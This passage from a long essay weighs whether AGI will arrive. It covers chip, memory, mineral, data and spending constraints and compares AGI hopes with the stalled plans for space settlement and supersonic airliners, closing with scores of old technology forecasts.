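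The chip factories are a more dangerous weak point. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips and, by most estimates, about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors, mainly in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade or invasion could halt most of that supply within weeks, and replacing it would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and didn't begin volume production there until late 2024, even though it was building in peacetime with experienced engineers and ASML's help.

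Even so, a war over Taiwan would probably only postpone AGI. Chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep working, and Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines. Elon Musk's planned Terafab factory should get its first EUV machine in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* (2026). China gives some evidence of how long a determined state would need to replace ASML, since the Dutch government has never let the company sell EUV machines there. A Reuters investigation in December 2025 found that Chinese engineers had built a prototype but hadn't yet made working chips with it.

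A permanent loss would need something worse, such as a world too poor to support the industry. An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and its owners can pay for it only because people buy enormous numbers of phones, computers and servers. A much smaller economy might have the blueprints for the chips and enough electricity to run one large AI project, and still be unable to make the chips. AGI could fail to arrive for this reason, but the main cause would be the economic collapse. The collapse would also have to be permanent, or at least last until people forgot how the machines worked.

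### Memory

A processor can work only as fast as it can fetch data, so AI chips sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it in large amounts, and SK Hynix has about 57% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026).

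Chey Tae-won, who chairs SK Hynix's parent group, said in March 2026 that wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding more would take at least four to five years. New plants from Samsung and Micron should start production in 2028. In October SK Hynix warned that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028.

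SK Hynix has an interest in forecasting a long shortage, since buyers who expect years of scarcity are more likely to sign long contracts at high prices. The company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, a margin of about 80%. That margin is the best reason to think the shortage will end, because it gives every memory maker a strong incentive to expand. The shortage could also end early if AI companies cut their spending. SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value by late October, partly because investors expected such cuts.

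AI companies are outbidding other buyers for memory. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its record budget to higher prices for memory and other components. In February the research firm Gartner predicted that PC shipments would fall 10.4% in 2026 because of memory prices. A well-funded AGI project can get the memory it needs, but it has to pay more and may have to wait.

### Copper, gallium and helium

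Minerals are the inputs most likely to physically run out, because the Earth contains a limited amount of each. The three minerals that people worry about most pose quite different problems.

| Mineral | Use in AI hardware | Where it comes from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Wiring and power equipment | Many countries; Chile mines about a quarter | Shortage |
| Gallium | Lasers and power electronics | China refines nearly all of it | Chokepoint |
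| Helium | Cooling wafers in chip factories | Mostly the United States and Qatar | Chokepoint, and eventually depletion |

A common industry estimate is that data centres need about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Building another 100 gigawatts of them would take 2.7 million tonnes, or about 12% of the 23 million tonnes mined worldwide each year. Spread over five years, that is a little over 2% of mine output a year. New copper mines often take more than fifteen years to go from discovery to production, so prices could rise sharply if power grids and electric cars need more copper at the same time. But recyclers can recover the copper used in data centres.

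Gallium is more common in the Earth's crust than lead. China dominates the supply because it extracts gallium cheaply while refining aluminium ore, and most other producers gave up competing. China banned exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025. Other countries could extract gallium from their own refineries within a few years if they were willing to pay more. The main AI processors are made of silicon, so a gallium embargo would first affect the parts around them.

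Helium is the one material here that people lose for good, because it rises through the atmosphere and escapes into space. It comes mainly from natural gas fields, and Qatar normally supplies about a third of it. Maruccia, in *SK Hynix boss says the memory chip shortage is going to last*, gives a drone strike on a Qatari helium facility as an example of how war can disrupt chipmaking. Qatar's exports also normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz, where shipping was disrupted in 2026. TSMC still reported 41% growth afterwards, but companies may have been drawing on stocks, so this doesn't show that chipmakers could withstand a longer disruption. They can recycle helium, and air contains about five parts per million of it, so a buyer rich enough to extract it would never run out completely.

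### Training data

Developers train language models on text that people have written, and have already used much of what is freely available. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

A widely used rule, from work at DeepMind in 2022, is to increase training data in proportion to the square root of compute. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A developer who started there and followed the rule would reach 300 trillion tokens, 20 times as many, when compute had grown to 400 times (20²) its starting level. After that, adding chips alone would help less.

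Unlike helium, text isn't used up when it is read. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that models learn almost as much from training on the same text up to four times as from an equal amount of new text. Four times the data supports 16 times the compute under the square-root rule, so repetition would raise the limit from a 400-fold increase in compute to about 6,400-fold. No government controls the supply of text either, although publishers can sue or charge for access. The main constraint is that new text accumulates only as fast as people write it.

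Developers can also have models produce training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each new model learned only from the output of the one before, rare but genuine patterns disappeared and the text eventually turned into nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the human data alongside the synthetic data prevented this collapse. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and reliable examples are much harder to produce for tasks such as running a hospital well.

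Children learn from far fewer words than language models do, which suggests that the data limit comes from current methods and isn't inherent to intelligence. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Llama 3's developers used about 150,000 times as many tokens. The comparison exaggerates how little data a child needs, because the child also has eyes, hands and an evolved brain. Still, it is hard to argue that 300 trillion tokens are too few for a machine to learn what people learn from so much less. If developers never find a better method, they may stall for lack of ideas rather than data.

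*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024) compared the main limits. It estimated that by 2030 electricity would allow a single training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, chips about 9 × 10²⁹ and data about 2 × 10³⁰, all with wide margins of error. Even the lowest of these is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch expected chip production to be held back by memory and by the packaging that joins memory to processors, and it was right about memory. The estimates describe what companies could build if they were willing to pay, and their willingness is now in more doubt than it was in 2024.

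### How long spending can keep growing

In April 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend about $725 billion on data centres, chips and other capital that year, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The world's total output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If their spending kept growing by 77%, it would equal today's world output after n years, where:

725 × 1.77ⁿ = 120,000, so n = ln(120,000 / 725) / ln(1.77) ≈ 8.9

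Four companies cannot spend everything the world produces, so growth in their spending has to slow well before 2035. Forecasters already expect it to. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) cites a projection of $935 billion for 2027, a rise of 28%. Even at that slower rate, the four companies' spending would reach 5% of today's world output in about 2035.

So far the spending has hardly slowed. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that it passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but it blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late.

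Most of the companies can no longer pay for all this out of their earnings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that four of the five big spenders, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The fifth company in that count is SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

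Lenders have become nervous too. By late November, bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were yielding almost 18%, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default (Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*). Some of the funding is also circular, with suppliers backing their own customers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, so if OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would lose a customer and have to cover the payments it guaranteed.

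Customers now cover part of the bill. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute, including only $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, according to calculations from the company's filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

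Even a small profit matters, because a company that earns enough to pay for its research needs investors only to expand it. If Anthropic had lost access to outside funding in July, it could in principle have carried on at about the same level for as long as its customers stayed.

It has promised to do far more than carry on, though. Its five largest compute deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its revenue at the second quarter's pace. OpenAI has commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade, and its sales have stalled. It ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). (Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets,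 WSJ reports* notes that it couldn't immediately verify this.)

Demand for computing power looks healthier. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that analysts have trimmed their spending forecasts, while companies that rent out chips say customers have lined up for years. Investors are also still funding AI companies. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion in November in the largest stock market listing on record, although its shares soon fell (Reuters, *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*).

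### If spending slows before AGI

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his essays on AI and compute. One of his reasons concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies could at first increase it cheaply because it used only a tiny share of their training compute. Once it uses half, multiplying it by ten makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Part of the recent progress may therefore have come from cheap increases in reinforcement learning that companies can't repeat.

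If Ord is right, the danger for AGI is a self-reinforcing slowdown. Models would improve more slowly, customers and investors would lose interest, and smaller budgets could then slow progress further. Something similar happened in the periods that researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for the British government, which then cut funding at most universities. American military funders lost patience around the same time. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that followed rules taken from human specialists, but the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

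Research continued through both AI winters on much less money. In 1997, when neural networks were out of fashion, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for networks with long-lasting memory. It was later widely used in speech recognition and translation. Chips also kept improving because people wanted them for other uses. The neural network that started the present boom in 2012 ran on two Nvidia cards made for video games.

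Two recoveries are too few to prove that a third would follow. AI companies are now among the most important buyers of advanced chips, so a crash could badly damage chip research, whereas the 1987 crash hardly affected most of the computer industry. However, NDTV Profit reports that analysts compare the present boom to the telecom bust of 1999–2001, which ruined many investors but left fibre-optic cables that later companies used cheaply. AI chips go out of date faster than cables, but ASML's machines, the factories and the grid connections would remain after a crash.

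Some investors would welcome a slowdown. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports a Wall Street veteran's view that limits on spending are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". A gentle slowdown in 2027 might make AGI more likely in the long run if it prevented a crash in 2029 that would scare off investors for a generation.

### Doing more with the same chips

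Money buys more each year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a nearly threefold gain each year. In 2025 Aaron Scher roughly estimated a gain of as much as 60-fold a year, based on how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones on benchmarks.

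Researchers often combine chips and efficiency into effective compute, the amount of calculation multiplied by how well it is used. Developers have recently roughly quadrupled the compute for leading models each year. This table shows how many years it would take to increase effective compute 1,000-fold under different assumptions.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 30% a year | Compute stops growing |
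|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.8 years | 5.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

If these gains continued without more compute, even completely halting compute growth would delay developers by only a few years. But the gains might not continue. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, as the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration showed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured gains came from a few inventions that help large models much more than small ones. If so, part of the apparent improvement in algorithms is a benefit of scale and would fade once scale stopped growing. The 60-fold figure is also a weak guide to reaching AGI because it measures how fast others catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Smaller models can catch up by learning from bigger ones,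 but developers of the first AGI would have no existing AGI to copy.

The price of a fixed level of ability has also been falling, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the task, Epoch AI found in 2025. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, does the same work as the previous version for about 40% less. Google Research has found a way to run models with far less memory, and memory makers' shares fell when investors heard about it, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). One analyst thought cheaper AI might eventually increase demand for memory.

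Falling costs also fit Bostrom's argument that a neglected project gets easier as the rest of science advances. Suppose that building AGI today would take a $10 trillion training run, more than anyone would pay. If cost-efficiency tripled each year, the same run would cost about $170 million after ten years. If it rose by only 20% a year, the run would cost $1.6 trillion after ten years and about $1 billion after fifty. Lack of money could then prevent AGI only if the gains also stopped, or if something else ended the research during those fifty years.

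## Space settlement as a precedent

In 1969 many well-informed people expected to see human settlements on the Moon and Mars within their lifetimes. Settlement was physically possible, rockets had improved enormously in twelve years, and the world's richest country employed thousands of engineers who wanted to go. Fifty-seven years later, nobody lives beyond low Earth orbit. This history matters for AGI because people were confident about space settlement in 1969 for much the same reasons that people are confident about AGI today.

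### The plans for Mars and the orbital colonies

In the summer of 1969, Vice President Spiro Agnew gave NASA thirty days to prepare a plan for Mars. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented it on 4 August, two weeks after Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, to the Space Task Group, a committee setting goals for the years after Apollo (NASA, *Manned Mars Landing*, 1969). The committee's report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within fifteen years. NASA's fastest schedule had a mission in 1981, and the committee recommended going before the end of the century.

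Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, told Agnew that people would certainly claim the planets. "The question is when?" he said, according to *Humans to Mars*, a history of mission planning, and he suggested the early 1980s. Besides a Mars landing, the plans included a station for 50 to 100 people in Earth orbit, a smaller one around the Moon, a Moon base for 25 people and a reusable shuttle to serve them all, according to The Hill's *NASA’s forgotten plan to land people on Mars in the 1980s*.

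The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill thought planets were the wrong place to live. In a 1974 article in *Physics Today* he proposed building colonies in open space from material mined on the Moon. The largest would be cylinders 32 kilometres long and 3.2 kilometres in radius, housing up to 20 million people on the inside surface. Spinning a cylinder presses its residents against the wall as gravity would, and the time it needs for one turn is:

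T = 2π√(r/g)

With a radius r of 3,200 metres and Earth's gravity g of 9.8 metres per second squared, each rotation takes about 114 seconds. The design needed no new physics. O'Neill thought a first colony for 10,000 people could be ready by 1988 for about $30 billion, and the large cylinders by 2008. The colonists would support themselves by building satellites that collected sunlight and beamed the energy to Earth. Senator William Proxmire, who oversaw NASA's budget, promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy."

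Official plans continued in 1986, when the National Commission on Space, chaired by Paine, made "settling the Solar System" a goal of the American programme. The space shuttle *Challenger* had broken up a few months earlier, killing its crew. The astronaut Sally Ride, whom NASA had asked for a new strategy, told Congress in 1987 that the space programme aspired to the commission's visions but had to deal with a very different reality (*Astronaut Sally Ride's Mission to Mars (1987)* (2015)).

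| Year of plan | Who set the date | Date for the first crewed Mars mission | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | NASA, on its fastest schedule | 1981 | 12 |
| 1986 | National Commission on Space | 2015 | 29 |
| 1990 | President George H. W. Bush | 2019 | 29 |
| 2017 | Elon Musk | 2024 | 7 |

All of these dates have passed. President Nixon approved only one of the 1969 proposals, the shuttle. Apollo 17 left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has landed there since.

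### Why the plans stalled

The United States went to the Moon mainly to beat the Soviet Union. President Kennedy told NASA's chief in private in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space", and that the agency shouldn't be spending so much for any other reason. That reason was gone once Apollo 11 had landed. The Space Task Group wrote, in the same report that recommended going to Mars, that "for the short term, the race with the Soviets has been won", and that the public's frustration over Soviet successes, which had helped win support for Apollo in 1961, was gone.

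Other causes were competing for the money. *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes how Ralph Abernathy, Martin Luther King's successor, led civil rights demonstrators to Cape Canaveral just before the Apollo 11 launch to confront Paine. By then the cuts were several years old. NASA's yearly spending had dropped from a peak of almost $6 billion to about $4 billion, and its workforce, including contractors, from 420,000 to about 190,000. Its share of the federal budget has fallen from about 4.4% in 1966 to roughly a third of one percent today.

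Businesses might have continued towards Mars without political support if each step had paid for the next. Companies and governments did buy satellites for communications, weather forecasting and navigation. These improved for decades, and selling them became a large, profitable industry. But none of the satellites needed a crew, so the industry didn't bring anybody much closer to living in space.

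O'Neill's power satellites were meant to fix this, but they depended on cheap launches, which the shuttle was supposed to provide. NASA had predicted that each flight would cost about $10 million, or roughly $55 million in 2010 dollars. The shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years at an average of about $1.5 billion a flight, more than 25 times the prediction.

Cost estimates also rose as engineers looked more closely at what a settlement would need. In 1975 a summer study by NASA and Stanford University put the cost of a colony for 10,000 people at about $190 billion, nearly five times O'Neill's figure after adjusting for inflation. When President George H. W. Bush proposed a Moon base and a Mars mission in 1989, estimates of around $500 billion ended most of the support in Congress.

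### Living without supplies from Earth

Biologist Kelly Weinersmith and cartoonist Zach Weinersmith set out to write a hopeful book about settling space, but *A City on Mars* (2023) turned out sceptical. They argue that rockets are the easier part. Nobody knows whether a woman could safely carry a pregnancy in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, or whether a child would grow up healthy there. Martian soil contains perchlorates, salts that can damage the thyroid. Nearly everything doctors know about the human body in space comes from selected adults who spent a year or less in orbit, mostly inside Earth's magnetic field.

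The Weinersmiths also discuss Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of glasshouses in Arizona where eight people began a two-year stay in 1991. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the designers expected, and its share of the air fell from 21% to about 14% before the managers pumped more in. The complex covered about 1.3 hectares. At the same area per person, a million people would need some 1,600 square kilometres of glasshouse, about the area of Greater London.

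Shipping in supplies wouldn't be much easier. An astronaut's food, with packaging, weighs about 1.8 kilograms a day, so a million colonists would need about 660,000 tonnes a year. Musk has imagined 1,000 Starship launches a year, each carrying 100 people or 100 tonnes of cargo, according to Universe Today's *SpaceX Makes a Huge Pivot, Wants to Build on the Moon Instead*. The food alone would take about 6,600 launches a year.

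Tom Murphy, the astrophysicist who argued with a colleague about plenitude, guesses on Do the Math that engineers have demonstrated perhaps 0.1%, or possibly 0.001%, of what living off Earth would take. He says he would be easier to convince if somebody ran a self-supporting colony for decades on Mount Everest or ten metres under the sea. Both places are far easier to live in than Mars. Everest has air, though thin, and help is at most days away.

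The percentage is a guess, and the comparison is weak. Nobody has tried to build a self-supporting town on Everest, mainly because people don't want one, and anyone who wanted to live there could have food carried up. The South Pole is a better test because people have reasons to be there. Americans have occupied a research station at the Pole continuously since the 1950s, and they still fly or haul in their food, fuel and spare parts. Nuclear submarines make their own oxygen and fresh water but have to return to port when the food runs out. So people can live in terrible places for long periods, but in every case so far they have depended on supplies from elsewhere.

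The 1969 plans, however, ended because they lost their political motive and had no income to replace it, before life support or the other hard technical problems could stop them. NASA's budget was already shrinking, and nobody had yet tried to build a large closed habitat. The Space Task Group listed "highly reliable life support systems" among the things still to be developed, but the programme that would have developed them never started.

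### The airliners that stopped getting faster

Space travel wasn't the only technology whose progress looked unstoppable in the 1960s. In Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), the text of a talk to designers, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagines a Boeing engineer of 1965 trying to picture air travel fifty years later. Airliners had flown at 170 kilometres an hour in the 1920s, 333 in the 1930s, 480 in the 1940s and nearly 1,000 in the 1950s. If the engineer had extended the trend over the six decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, he would have predicted:

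1,000 × (1,000/170)² ≈ 34,600 km/h

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 28,000 km/h. Boeing's 787, an airliner of the 2010s, flies at about 900 km/h, slightly slower than the jet airliners of the 1950s.

Boeing, the engineer's employer, made the same mistake. It put its best people on the 2707, a planned airliner that would fly at almost three times the speed of sound, and left the 747 to what Cegłowski calls the B team. Boeing considered the 747 a stopgap. It expected airlines to turn the plane into a freighter once supersonic travel took over, so it added the hump to make loading freight easier. Pan Am, meanwhile, had more than 90,000 people on a waiting list for flights to the Moon.

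Cegłowski gives three reasons why the future he describes never came. Faster planes cost more to design and burned vast amounts of fuel. They had side effects that Boeing hadn't expected people to mind, such as sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer. The slower planes were also good enough, because few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. Congress stopped funding the 2707 in 1971. Britain and France did build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen entered airline service.

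Concorde counts against predictions that AGI will transform the economy more than against predictions that it will exist. The supersonic airliner was built, but the forecast that speeds would keep rising and everyone would fly supersonic was wrong. Similarly, a machine that matched capable humans would still be AGI even if it cost too much for anyone but a few rich customers.

Cegłowski thought that computing was about to level off, as aviation had. Processor speeds had stalled around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot, and phones and laptops already did what most people wanted. He expected the internet of 2060 to look much as it did in 2014. It is too early to judge that forecast, but his claim that the industry was turning away from very high performance has not held up. Chipmakers got around the heat problem by putting more processors on each chip, and AI developers found a use for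 as many processors as the factories could make. A new use can restart a trend that had stalled for lack of demand, though nobody has found such a use for supersonic airliners yet.

### The Moon and Mars in late 2026

NASA's Artemis programme aims to return astronauts to the Moon. In April 2026, Artemis II flew four astronauts around it, the first crew to travel that far since 1972. NASA had planned to land on the next flight, Artemis III, but in February it changed that flight to a test in Earth orbit. In 2027, a crew will practise docking with prototype landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. The landing is now planned for Artemis IV in 2028. Wattles (2026), in *NASA abruptly adds a new step to its path to moon landing*, reported that oversight officials seriously doubted that date. NASA (2026) confirmed the 2028 date in October, saying that both companies had simplified their designs. NASA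 also aims to send a crew to Mars but has set no date.

The United States, which landed people on the Moon six times, therefore can't do so now. Lori Glaze, who helps run the programme, said in June that NASA was "trying to bring back that capability" (MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year*). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, complained that engineers who launch only every three years lose their skills, according to The News International's *NASA restructures Artemis mission, pushing first lunar landing to 2028*. People lost this ability because they stopped paying for it, which contradicts effective accelerationists' description of progress as a ratchet that turns only one way. Although they kept the drawings and the scientific knowledge, recovering the ability has taken decades. Inverse's *Artemis 2028 Moon Landing Is On Track* (2026) puts the cost of Artemis since 2012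 at $93 billion.

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to build a city on Mars. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX would build one on the Moon first, because that could take less than ten years, while Mars would take "20+ years". Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days but for Mars only every 26 months, so engineers can learn from their mistakes much faster on the Moon. He still hopes to start building the Mars city in five to seven years (NDTV's *Moon Before Mars*).

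IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Won't Get Paid His New SpaceX Bonus* reports that the prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing promises Musk a billion extra shares if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. The prospectus gives no timetable, and LatestLY's *Inside Musk’s SpaceX IPO Prospectus* points out that nobody can yet transport even one person there. Antena 3's *Elon Musk ar putea primi 1 miliard de acțiuni SpaceX* reports that traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending people to Mars by 2030. The bonus shows what Musk wants, but because it pays out only after the colony exists, it commits the company to very little spending on Mars before then.

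The rocket itself is making progress. Starship completed its first successful orbital flight in September 2026. On the next flight, in November, the upper stage circled the Earth 14 times before the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it, the first such recovery. SpaceX lost the booster on that flight after a low-fuel alarm (IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*).

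### The shared dream of space and AI

Many people who expect AGI also expect space settlement, and some are working on both. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, early in 2026. NDTV Profit's *SpaceX IPO Opens Tomorrow* describes a prospectus that includes plans for AI data centres in orbit and factories on the Moon to make AI satellites. Bezos, who studied at Princeton while O'Neill taught there, has presented O'Neill's cylinders as humanity's long-term future.

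In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker criticizes the hopes for superintelligence and space empires together. He argues that they belong to a single ideology among technology billionaires, in which growth never ends and technology solves every problem, including death. He says Earth was a better place to live just after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs than Mars is now. This is a good reply to the SpaceX prospectus, which says "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs". A shelter on a ruined Earth would still have water, normal gravity and air outside.

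Becker is persuasive about why space settlement and AGI appeal to the same people, but their shared appeal is weak evidence about whether either will happen. People have wanted to fly, to turn lead into gold and to live forever for similar reasons, and only flight has become practical. The case against settling Mars rests on radiation, soil and gravity, none of which is an obstacle to AGI.

Space settlement may also depend on AGI. Musk's plan needs robots to build the habitats, grow the food and run the life support, and they would have to make their own decisions because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. If so, settlement may have stalled partly because labour in space costs so much, and AGI could remove that obstacle. The failure to settle Mars without AGI would then be weak evidence about whether people can build AGI.

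### How far the comparison holds

| | Space settlement | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit along the way | Satellites pay; people living in space have not | Companies sell each new model |
| Cost trend | Estimates rose as plans became detailed; launches have become much cheaper since 2010 | The largest projects cost more each year; any fixed level of ability costs less |
| Smallest useful scale | A colony that can feed and repair itself | A program that does one task |
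| Ease of copying | Every habitat needs its own materials and transport | Anyone with the files and enough chips can run another copy |
| Rivalry between states | Intense until 1969, then weak; now returning, with China aiming to land by 2030 | Intense between the United States and China |
| Partial success | Crews have lived in orbit since 2000, on supplies from Earth | Systems beat experts on many tests but still rely on people for important work |

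People give several of the same reasons for confidence in space settlement and AGI. In both cases, a steep trend seemed to lead to the goal, physics clearly allowed it, and prestige attracted money that a cautious investor would have withheld. The Boeing engineer's example shows how weak the trend was as evidence. His data were accurate and covered his whole lifetime, but the pattern still ended within the next few years.

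Profit is the biggest difference. NASA had one customer, the government, and when it lost interest nobody else took over. AI companies have millions of customers. Even if every government lost interest in AI, Anthropic's income could still pay for a lot of research. AI investment is also larger. At 4.4% of today's federal budget, NASA would get about $310 billion a year, less than half of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Much of that money comes from investors who expect future profits, so AI companies could lose funding if those investors lost faith, but they have more to fall back on than NASA did in 1970.

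Whether partial progress is useful matters almost as much. A Mars colony that grows 90% of its food still starves if supply ships stop coming, so its builders benefit little from self-sufficiency until it is nearly complete. AGI developers can proceed in small steps and earn money from most of them, since a model that can do 90% of a programmer's work is worth a lot of money.

Satellites suggest how the AI industry could succeed without building AGI. Spaceflight as a whole became profitable, but customers wanted signals and pictures, which the industry could supply without sending anyone up. AI customers may likewise want cheap, reliable tools for particular jobs more than a machine that can do nearly anything. The industry could then thrive for decades while AGI remained a side project. So far the market has moved the other way, and customers have paid for generality, which satellites never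 needed to be useful. A single general model now translates, writes code and answers legal questions, tasks for which companies once built separate systems.

### Delayed or refuted?

Enthusiasts reply that settlement is only delayed. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, calculated in 2018 that the shuttle had cost about $54,500 per kilogram to low orbit, while SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 cost about $2,700, a twentyfold fall. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, more than the shuttle did in thirty years. If SpaceX can reuse all of Starship, prices could fall much further. Malcolm Macdonald, president of the Royal Aeronautical Society, thinks that would fundamentally change the economics of reaching space (IBTimes UK).

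Space settlement fits the pattern Bostrom predicted, in which a neglected goal becomes easier because other work advances. Hardly anyone was paying for a Mars mission, but people were paying to launch satellites, and that money funded rockets a Mars mission could use. Someone who expects AGI to survive a long slump can reasonably cite this precedent as support.

Cheap rockets solve only part of the problem. If launches eventually cost $100 a kilogram, sending a year's food for a million people into Earth orbit would still cost about $66 billion, with most of the journey left to go. The colonists would have to grow their own food, and cheaper launches don't provide the knowledge needed to keep a sealed farm alive for decades. The Weinersmiths advise waiting, doing the biology first, and then going in large numbers. They doubt the schedule much more than they doubt that settlement will eventually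 happen.

Since people may yet settle Mars, a sceptic about AGI can't use this history to refute the claim that whatever is possible happens eventually. But the history does refute the claim that whatever is possible by a given date happens by that date. The Space Task Group judged that a Mars mission was achievable in 1981. If the engineers were right, a mission that was possible, planned and widely expected didn't happen. They may have been wrong about Mars, given how little they knew about life support. But a small Moon base in the 1980s was surely within reach of a country that had already landed there six times, and it wasn't built either. So even if AGI is possible by 2035 and many people want it, it doesn't follow that it must arrive by then.

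We can't estimate how often the inference fails from one example. Sceptics chose space settlement because it disappointed people, just as Murphy's correspondent chose walking on two legs because it worked. Suppose that 99% of the technologies that are possible and widely wanted arrive on time. The chance of at least one failure among 100 of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and among 500 it is over 99%. A critic who went looking would therefore almost certainly find a case like Mars even if such forecasts were nearly always right. To estimate odds from precedents, a forecaster needs a list of cases that someone chose before checking how they turned out.

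## Forecasting records and the odds given to AGI

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Researchers have since scored this list and other old forecasts to find out how often technologies arrive when well-informed people expect them.

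### Scoring old forecasts

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate a hundred forecasts by Kahn and Wiener. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant the expert wondered what the writers had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred passed.

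About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in other fields. The highest-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 while its costs fell. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly observes that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much of everything except electronics. Some forecasts failed only for lack of demand. Kay wrote that automated grocery stores were technically feasible, "but we don't want them."

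Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than their 45% record justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that called these innovations highly likely. They described a shorter list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning chances between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put each of the main hundred above 83%, although he admits the book is ambiguous about how far its lists were meant as predictions.

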